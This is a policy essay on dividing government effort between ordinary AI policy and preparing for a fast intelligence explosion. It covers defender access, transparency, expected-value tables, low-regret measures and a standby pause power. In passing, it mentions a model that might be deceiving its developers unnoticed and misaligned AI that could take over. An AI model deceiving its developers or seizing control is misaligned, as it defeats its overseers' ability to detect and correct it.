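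Near-term policy and preparation compete most in the short run. Over several years, routine work trains more people who can respond to a crisis, but a takeoff lasting a year would leave little time to train anyone. A government could ease the shortage by hiring early, but the United States has recently been cutting staff. WilmerHale expects Congress to ask how staff and budget cuts have weakened the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect power grids, hospitals and other essential services. Those cuts harm people facing ordinary cybercrime today and would leave the country weaker if AI attacks became much more capable next year.

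### Spreading AI for defence and restricting dangerous models

Resilience and nonproliferation can conflict over the same model. Anthropic's Project Glasswing lets selected organisations use its strongest models to find flaws in their software. According to *Locked Down*, the company wanted to give more organisations access, but the government stopped it. Officials also asked OpenAI to hold back its GPT-5.6 models temporarily. Defenders who had to wait lost time to repair their systems, but the delay also kept the models from some attackers.

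A government can reduce this conflict by giving defenders access first. Suppose a company lets 200 software makers and hospitals use a new model three months before anyone else. The 200 can start their repairs during those months, while attackers get nothing from the official release. Toner's adaptation buffer relies on much the same idea. But a small clinic outside the group benefits only if its software supplier is in the group, finishes the repair, and gets the clinic to install it. Restricting access for longer would give the supplier more time, but the clinic would still depend on whoever chose the 200.

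A company can still refuse dangerous requests after releasing a closed model. Leicht reports that Anthropic got government approval for Claude Fable 5 by explaining and demonstrating its classifiers, programs that check for dangerous requests and block them. These safeguards allow fairly wide access, but they don't work for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can remove them.

Open models are therefore where the two aims conflict most. They are cheap, a hospital can run one without sending patients' records to another company, and no foreign government can cut off the supply. But once a developer has openly released a dangerous model, nobody can take it back. Leicht wants researchers to look for ways to separate a model's dangerous abilities from its general ones, so that users could not easily train the dangerous ones back in. That would remove much of the conflict, but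 nobody knows whether it is possible. Until then, governments will have to decide case by case. They should probably be more permissive about models that help defenders find software flaws than about models that help design pathogens, because a software company can repair a flaw much faster than a country can vaccinate its population.

### Openness about research and security

Chan and colleagues want governments to see how far companies have automated their research, and Kokotajlo would let the whole world see almost everything. Security experts would rather have as few people as possible know how a model works, because each additional person, whether an employee or an evaluator, could sell the information or have it stolen.

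How serious the conflict is depends on what a company reveals:

| Information | Use to safety researchers and officials | Danger if it leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research done by AI | Shows whether research is speeding up | Helps nobody copy the model, but may alarm a rival government |
| Accident reports | Show how systems fail | May describe a weakness that attackers can still use |
| Training code and new algorithms | Let outsiders look for faults that the company missed | Help rivals and foreign states to catch up |
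| Model weights | Let outsiders study the model directly | Give a thief the model itself |

The figures that governments most need in order to notice an intelligence explosion are therefore among the safest to share. But a government might panic if it learned that its rival's research had become five times as fast, so officials may want to show the figures to a few people first. It is hardest to decide whether to share training code and algorithms, because outside experts could do the most good by examining them, but a competitor could also gain the most by copying them.

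Secrecy can also make a government less safe. Leicht reports that the administration declined to publish its framework for access to frontier models and planned to make classified decisions about which models need the security agencies' attention. He expects intelligence agencies to argue that only they have the information and clearances to oversee AI, an argument that becomes more convincing with each document they classify. Outside researchers would then find it harder to correct the agencies' mistakes. An agency might protect a model's weights from foreign spies but never discover that the model had been deceiving its developers.

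Leicht suggests keeping civilian agencies involved, protecting whistleblowers who work on military AI, and creating an investigator like the US National Transportation Safety Board, which examines transport accidents and can demand evidence but doesn't regulate airlines or railways. An AI version could read confidential records after an accident and publish what went wrong without releasing the code. It would need strong security, because spies and criminals would want a collection of every company's accident reports.

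## How to divide effort when the speed is unknown

Current estimates of how fast AI will advance allow for both an explosion and a slowdown, so a government has to divide its effort between ordinary policy and preparation without knowing which will happen. But it can work out which unknowns matter most to the decision and how much it would lose by guessing wrong.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a government has a fixed amount of effort to divide. The table shows how much good it would do by putting all of it into one approach, compared with doing nothing.

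| | AI improves slowly | AI improves fast |
|---|---|---|
| All effort on ordinary policy | 10 | 2 |
| All effort on preparation | 1 | 12 |

Let *p* be the chance that AI improves fast. The expected value of ordinary policy is 10(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 10 − 8*p*. For preparation it is (1 − *p*) + 12*p*, or 1 + 11*p*. The two are equal when 19*p* = 9, which makes *p* about 47%. A government that had to choose one would therefore switch entirely from ordinary policy to preparation if its estimate of *p* rose from 46% to 48%.

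Real governments can do some of each, and the first efforts in a field usually achieve more than later ones. A ministry with no AI experts gains a lot by hiring one, but much less by hiring its hundredth. A simple way to represent this is to let value rise with the square root of effort, so that four times the effort does twice the good. If a share *x* of the effort goes to preparation, the total value is:

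(10 − 8*p*)√(1 − *x*) + (1 + 11*p*)√*x*

The best split is the one where moving a little effort either way gains nothing. Setting the derivative to zero gives:

*x*/(1 − *x*) = ((1 + 11*p*)/(10 − 8*p*))²

With *p* at 30%, the right-hand side is (4.3/7.6)², or 0.32, so *x* is 24%. A government that thinks fast growth is fairly unlikely should still put about a quarter of its effort into preparing for it.

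| Chance of fast growth | Best share for preparation |
|---|---|
| 5% | 3% |
| 10% | 5% |
| 20% | 13% |
| 30% | 24% |
| 40% | 39% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 70% | 80% |

The other inputs matter too. The next table keeps the chance at 30% and changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Best share for preparation |
|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| Ordinary policy is worth 0 in fast growth, not 2 | 27% |
| Ordinary policy is worth 5 in fast growth, not 2 | 20% |
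| Preparation is worth 6 in fast growth, not 12 | 10% |
| Preparation is worth 24 in fast growth, not 12 | 52% |
| Preparation is worth 4 in slow growth, not 1 | 41% |
| Value rises with effort to the power 0.8, not 0.5 | 5% |

In this example, whether ordinary policy would be useless in an intelligence explosion barely changes the split, though people argue about it a lot. Whether preparation would work matters much more. A sceptic who thinks emergency plans would fail has a better reason to spend less on them than one who only thinks ordinary policy would cope fairly well.

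If the government now puts 1% of its effort into preparation, a little more effort would do 5.6 times as much good there as in ordinary policy. The government could then be sure that it should prepare more, even without knowing exactly where to stop.

### Lead time and the value of waiting

The example assumes that preparation is finished in time. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, where "transformative" roughly means that the AI could take over the world if misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific progress. On his figures, a project that takes five years to produce results keeps 80% of its value. He also breaks down a forecast by Kokotajlo, which gives a 63% chance of such AI by the end of the next presidential term, in January 2033. A project that produced results only then would keep 37% of its value.

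Applying those discounts to the 12 points for preparation lowers its best share from 24% to 18% on Ord's figures and to 7% on Kokotajlo's. Someone who expects powerful AI soon might therefore put less effort into slow preparations than someone who expects it later, and should look instead for preparations that take only months, such as writing an emergency plan.

Slow projects can still be worthwhile. Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, summarises Ord's argument that the chance of AI arriving first might halve a project's expected value, but the project could still be the best choice if it would otherwise do ten times as much good as the alternatives. Ord also thinks each person can specialise. A government needs people to work on next year's dangers and to build institutions for 2040, but different people can do each.

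Waiting for evidence is attractive when a measure has large downsides and is hard to reverse. Suppose restricting AI research would do 3 points of harm whether or not it proved necessary, and prevent 12 points of harm if growth was fast. The chance of fast growth is again 30%.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict now | 0.3 × 12 − 3 | 0.6 |
| Wait a year for certain knowledge, and lose nothing by waiting | 0.3 × (12 − 3) | 2.7 |
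| Wait a year, by which time the restriction can prevent only 30% of the harm | 0.3 × (3.6 − 3) | 0.2 |
| Spend 0.3 now on being ready to act quickly, and still prevent 90% of the harm | 0.3 × (10.8 − 3) − 0.3 | 2.0 |

Waiting is the best choice if nothing is lost by it, but if AI capabilities grow fast, waiting could forfeit most of the benefit of acting. Spending a little now on a draft law, trained inspectors and regular statistics keeps most of the advantage of waiting. Economists use the term "option value" for the value of being able to decide later, and *Radical Optionality* is largely an argument for investing heavily in it.

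The table assumes that clear evidence will arrive. Ord doubts this, and expects the uncertainty to last until events are already under way, when only the crudest responses will be left. He compares a minister who picks the most convenient forecast to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

Better evidence about how fast AI will improve would be valuable if it came before the government divided its effort. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, calls for making the reduction of uncertainty a major policy goal. In the first example, knowing the speed in advance would raise the expected value of the best split from 8.7 points to 10.7, or by 22%.

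### Where extra effort matters most

Cotton-Barratt and Ord argued in an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that an extra hour of work might make more difference in the case of fast growth, even if that case is unlikely. If AI took years to go from human level to far beyond it, researchers could see what kind of system they faced, and public alarm might bring in perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as had gone before. Work done today would then be a small part of the total. In a takeoff lasting weeks or months, today's work might be most of it. They therefore thought technical researchers should generally concentrate on fast takeoff.

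They gave different advice to people choosing an overall strategy, who can affect how likely a fast takeoff is. For example, AI modelled closely on the brain might be harder to understand, which would be dangerous if takeoff was fast, but it might also be worse at improving itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. A planner who assumed a fast takeoff would overlook that second effect.

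The same applies to a government deciding whether to slow AI down. Suppose that, before policy adds anything, the world is worth 100 points if growth is slow and 60 if it is fast. Cutting the chance of fast growth from 30% to 25% would then add 2 points, nearly a quarter of what the best split of effort achieves. The worked example leaves out this benefit because it treats *p* as fixed.

It isn't always obvious how to lower *p*, though. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests speeding up progress in algorithms now, as one of several ways to make the fastest period more manageable. That would leave fewer improvements to find when AI took over the research, and so spread the change over more time. But the change would also start sooner, so the slow preparations would be less likely to be ready.

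Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that the earliest scenarios don't always deserve extra weight. This rough research note is about when AI research becomes fully automated. How fast growth is afterwards is a separate question, though according to the note, a later takeoff would probably be slower. The note compares automation by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. The earliest date leaves the fewest people working on the problem, so each one matters more, but later dates allow time to train researchers, learn more and spend money well.

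According to the note, people who can already do useful work on preventing an AI takeover make the most difference if automation comes fairly soon, while money for that work does more good if automation comes somewhat later. Work on other problems, such as preventing a small group from seizing power, probably makes the most difference if automation is more than ten years away. A government should therefore be wary of committing all its experts and money to the same work. It might assign its few AI specialists to urgent work and spend much of its new money training more.

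One commenter on *Broad Timelines* argues that work aimed at early AI tends to remain useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late AI is less often useful if AI comes early. This is plausible for securing model weights or setting up an incident hotline, but less so for proposals that depend on who is president or which company is ahead.

### What can be left to later AI

If future AI will be much better at solving problems than people are, governments might leave some problems for it. For example, human researchers would achieve little by searching for new drugs if AI was about to do the same job far faster. A sceptic could extend this to almost everything, arguing that preparations other than alignment won't matter if superintelligence is misaligned, and that an aligned superintelligence can do the preparing itself.

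*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts the argument for some problems, including nanotechnology, which will probably come late. It also gives several reasons why others can't wait, and each one works as a test:

1. Will the problem arrive before AI that can solve it? A group might use moderately capable AI to seize a country before any superintelligence existed.
2. Will an early decision set a precedent? Countries are now settling norms for autonomous weapons. The last major treaty on outer space has lasted nearly sixty years almost unchanged.
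3. Does the solution take years however clever the adviser is? People still have to negotiate treaties, build institutions and learn enough to judge the advice they get.
4. Is agreement possible only while nobody knows who will benefit? The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of all of them. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to share.

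The last three are ways an opportunity can close early. Some early work, such as reforming the procurement rules that keep officials from using advanced AI, also changes who will get help from AI and what kind.

These tests help a government decide what to start, but not how much to spend on it. They also assume that capable and trustworthy AI will eventually come. Anyone who doubts this has even less reason to put off a problem, because people will have to solve it without its help.

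Detailed work on a distant danger may turn out to be aimed at the wrong thing, because people have trouble foreseeing what will be needed. Ord warned of this in 2014 in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. He thought specific research then might have less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while building up people and resources might have ten times as much. At the time, experts typically expected human-level AI around 2040 or 2050. The danger is now much closer and easier to foresee, so this is a weaker reason for delay. But it is still a good reason to hire inspectors who can adapt before writing detailed rules for systems that don't exist yet.

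### The low-regret criteria

A government can also look for low-regret measures. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, an August 2026 post by Tim Fist, Saif Khan and colleagues, sets out criteria for choosing them. The post appeared in Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's newsletter, and summarises part of a longer report for the Institute for Progress, a think tank.

They want every measure to do the following:

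1. Restrict only those kinds of AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm.
2. Slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and preferably speed it up.
3. Cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research never becomes dangerous.
4. Avoid putting more careful companies and countries at a disadvantage.
5. Avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

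The second criterion reflects a worry about backlash. Fist and Khan's team fear that if something goes wrong, unprepared politicians will respond with blunt measures, such as a ban on new data centres, that would also hold back useful AI.

The criteria are useful for rejecting bad ideas, but not for ranking good ones. Suppose a third type of measure was worth 4 points whether AI improved slowly or fast. A government that wanted to minimise its greatest possible regret would put everything into this measure, because it would fall at most 8 points short of the best choice, compared with 9 for preparation and 10 for ordinary policy. But whatever the chance of fast growth, at least one of ordinary policy and preparation would have an expected value above 4. Wiblin lists choosing the plan that minimises regret, instead of the one that does the most good, among the mistakes that Ord often sees.

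People can also disagree about what counts as a low cost. The 23 recommendations include tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, which would cost some companies sales however fast AI improved. Fist and colleagues think a longer American lead is worth having anyway. Someone who cares less about the lead would not call these measures low-regret.

### Four measures compared

The four measures below range from nearly ordinary administration to an emergency power. The judgements in the table combine the points system, the deferral tests and the low-regret criteria.

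| Measure | Value if AI improves slowly | Value if AI improves fast | Main reason to start now | Hardest criterion to meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting on internal AI use | Small | Large, if officials can act on the figures | A speed-up is visible only against earlier figures | Fairness to careful companies, if reporting is voluntary |
| Gene-synthesis screening | Large | Large against engineered diseases, small against most other dangers | AI may help attackers before it helps defenders | Fairness to countries that screen |
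| Worker support that expands with unemployment | Moderate, mostly in recessions | Large once people lose jobs, none before | Nobody knows whose jobs will go | Low cost, if unemployment stays high |
| Standby power to pause training | None, with some risk of misuse | Possibly the largest | Legislation takes a year or more | Resistance to misuse |

Reporting on internal use takes little extra work because the companies already collect much of the information. OpenAI says that by mid-August 2026 its median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000 worth. It plans to keep publishing such information even if no law requires it. But a company that reports honestly may attract criticism that a secretive rival avoids, which is a good reason to make reporting compulsory for every company at the frontier.

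Fist and colleagues would have Congress require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research and to report incidents, but would leave figures on the progress of automation voluntary. A trigger rule would be hard to run on figures that a company could stop publishing. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in June 2026, would fill part of the gap by requiring companies to report an internal model that had shown, unprompted, that it could materially speed up or automate AI research. Officials might learn from such a report that the loop had started, but they would need regular figures to see how fast it was going.

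Gene-synthesis screening is the strongest candidate for a low-regret policy. DNA suppliers would check both their customers and the sequences those customers order. Fist and colleagues admit that experts disagree about how much AI helps novices make biological weapons, and that the measured effect was not significant as of mid-2025. Models have improved since then, but screening works whether or not the customer used AI, so its value would be high in both columns of the example.

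The deferral tests also support starting screening now. A future AI might design a much better screening program, but it could not make every supplier in the world install it overnight. However, screening does not stop someone who can make the DNA themselves, and a country with strict rules may lose orders to one without them. A government that did nothing else would also be unprepared for many other dangers, such as an AI system hacking power grids.

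Worker support could be set up in advance and cost almost nothing until people needed it. The United States already pays unemployment benefits for longer in states where unemployment is high. As a hypothetical example, Congress could add $1,000 a month for every unemployed person whenever the national rate exceeded 6%. At 5%, the program would cost nothing beyond administration. At 10%, about 17 million Americans would be unemployed, and the payments would cost roughly $200 billion a year. They would stop automatically when the rate fell back to 6%.

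The best reason to pass such a law now is that few people know whether they will need it. An accountant and an electrician might both support it today. If AI then replaced accountants but not electricians, the electricians would have less reason to pay for it. The agreement between the United States and China rests on the same logic.

A trigger based on the unemployment rate would miss people who give up looking for work, because they no longer count as unemployed. A trigger based on the share of adults in work would account for them, but it would have to allow for an ageing population. The measure protects people from one effect of AI but gives officials no control over the cause.

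Of the four, a standby power to pause training is the most valuable if growth is fast and the least attractive if it is slow. Until it is triggered, its main drawbacks are the work of designing and running the tests and the risk of misuse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes the point about tests for if-then commitments generally.

In the restriction example, being ready to restrict research was worth about 2 points, so the power to do so is worth having only if the risk of abuse subtracts less than that. Someone persuaded by the warnings in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* would subtract a lot. Congress could lower the risk with published conditions, quick court review and an expiry date.

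The same example suggests how strong the evidence should be before officials use the power. A pause that does 3 points of harm and would prevent 12 is worth imposing if the chance of the 12-point harm is above 3/12, or 25%. If a shorter pause did only 0.3 points of harm and prevented the same 12, a chance above 2.5% would be enough. A brief pause might not prevent as much, but the law could still let officials order a pause of a few weeks on weak evidence and require much stronger evidence to extend it.

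Fist and colleagues do not recommend this power, and say that automation does not currently justify such limits. They propose that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation write guidelines, including thresholds for unacceptable risk. If a threshold were crossed, officials would consider shifting people and computing power from risky research to safety work, defence and useful products. This would harm patients and customers less than a complete halt, but it may be harder to enforce, because inspectors would have to tell one kind of research from another.

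Getting other countries to join a pause would require a way to check how each side was using its chips, and by some optimistic estimates barely 50 people in the world work on that technology. A government that wants a usable standby power should pay for this research now and have reporting in place before the power takes effect.

### Whether the numbers are arbitrary

Many people distrust this sort of calculation because nobody can measure the inputs. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that attaching numbers to speculation makes it look more rigorous than it is. They accept that conclusive evidence of an existential risk may come too late, but point out that governments have to set priorities and don't worry much about risks such as alien invasion.

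The blogger titotal explains in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* why past data don't help much. Researchers can estimate the risk of a very large terrorist attack by extrapolating from many smaller ones. They can't do this for AI because it has caused far too few deaths, and they could learn little about much more powerful systems from a trend based on today's.

Those criticisms concern the chance of extinction, whereas *p* in the example is the chance of fast growth. Economists have some data on how research effort turns into better software, so *p* is easier to study than the chance of extinction, though still very uncertain. The point values are harder to defend than *p* because nobody has measured whether preparation would be worth 12 points, and the answer depends heavily on that number.

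Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that stating a probability makes a forecaster accountable. Hickman works for the forecasting site Metaculus and so has an interest in the matter, but a forecaster who repeatedly gives 90% to things that don't happen will indeed lose credibility, while one who only says fast growth is "possible" can never be wrong. Stating a probability helps most with questions that will be settled soon, such as whether AI will complete a certain research task by next summer, and much less with events that happen only once.

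A government that refuses to estimate the chance of fast growth still implies an estimate by how it divides its effort. If it puts 2% of its effort into preparation and accepts the other figures in the example, it is acting as if that chance is about 3.5%. It may have good reasons for choosing 2%, such as believing that preparation won't work. If it writes its figures down, other people can see which belief led to the 2% and dispute it.

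Mistakes in the split also matter less than they might seem to. Suppose experts can say only that the chance of fast growth, *p*, is between 10% and 50%. The ideal share for preparation then ranges from 5% to 54%, but a government that chooses 25% never loses more than 5% of the value it could have had if it knew *p* exactly. Spending nothing on preparation would lose about 32% if *p* was really 50%. The loss from choosing 25% would be larger if returns diminished more slowly, but a rough estimate of *p* can still be enough to avoid the worst mistakes.

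Some scholars would use "maximin," a rule that needs no probabilities and chooses the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. An article in Lawfare, an online publication about law and national security, notes that many writers on regulation think maximin may justify precaution when a technology creates a "nontrivial" risk of catastrophe. With the world worth 60 points in fast growth and 100 in slow growth before policy adds anything, fast growth is always the worst outcome. Maximin would therefore put about 97% of effort into preparation, whether the chance of fast growth was one in two or one in a million. Limiting the rule to "nontrivial" risks avoids this absurd result, but then somebody must judge how probable the catastrophe is.

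Very large stakes can similarly distort an expected-value calculation. If someone decides that preparation is worth 1,200 points in fast growth because it might prevent extinction, a 1% chance of fast growth is enough to give preparation 63% of all effort. The objection from Narayanan and Kapoor is strongest here, because a guess about the stakes outweighs every other consideration. The points should measure how much preparation would change the outcome. An excellent emergency plan for preventing extinction would deserve a high score, but a useless one would not, even though the stakes are the same.
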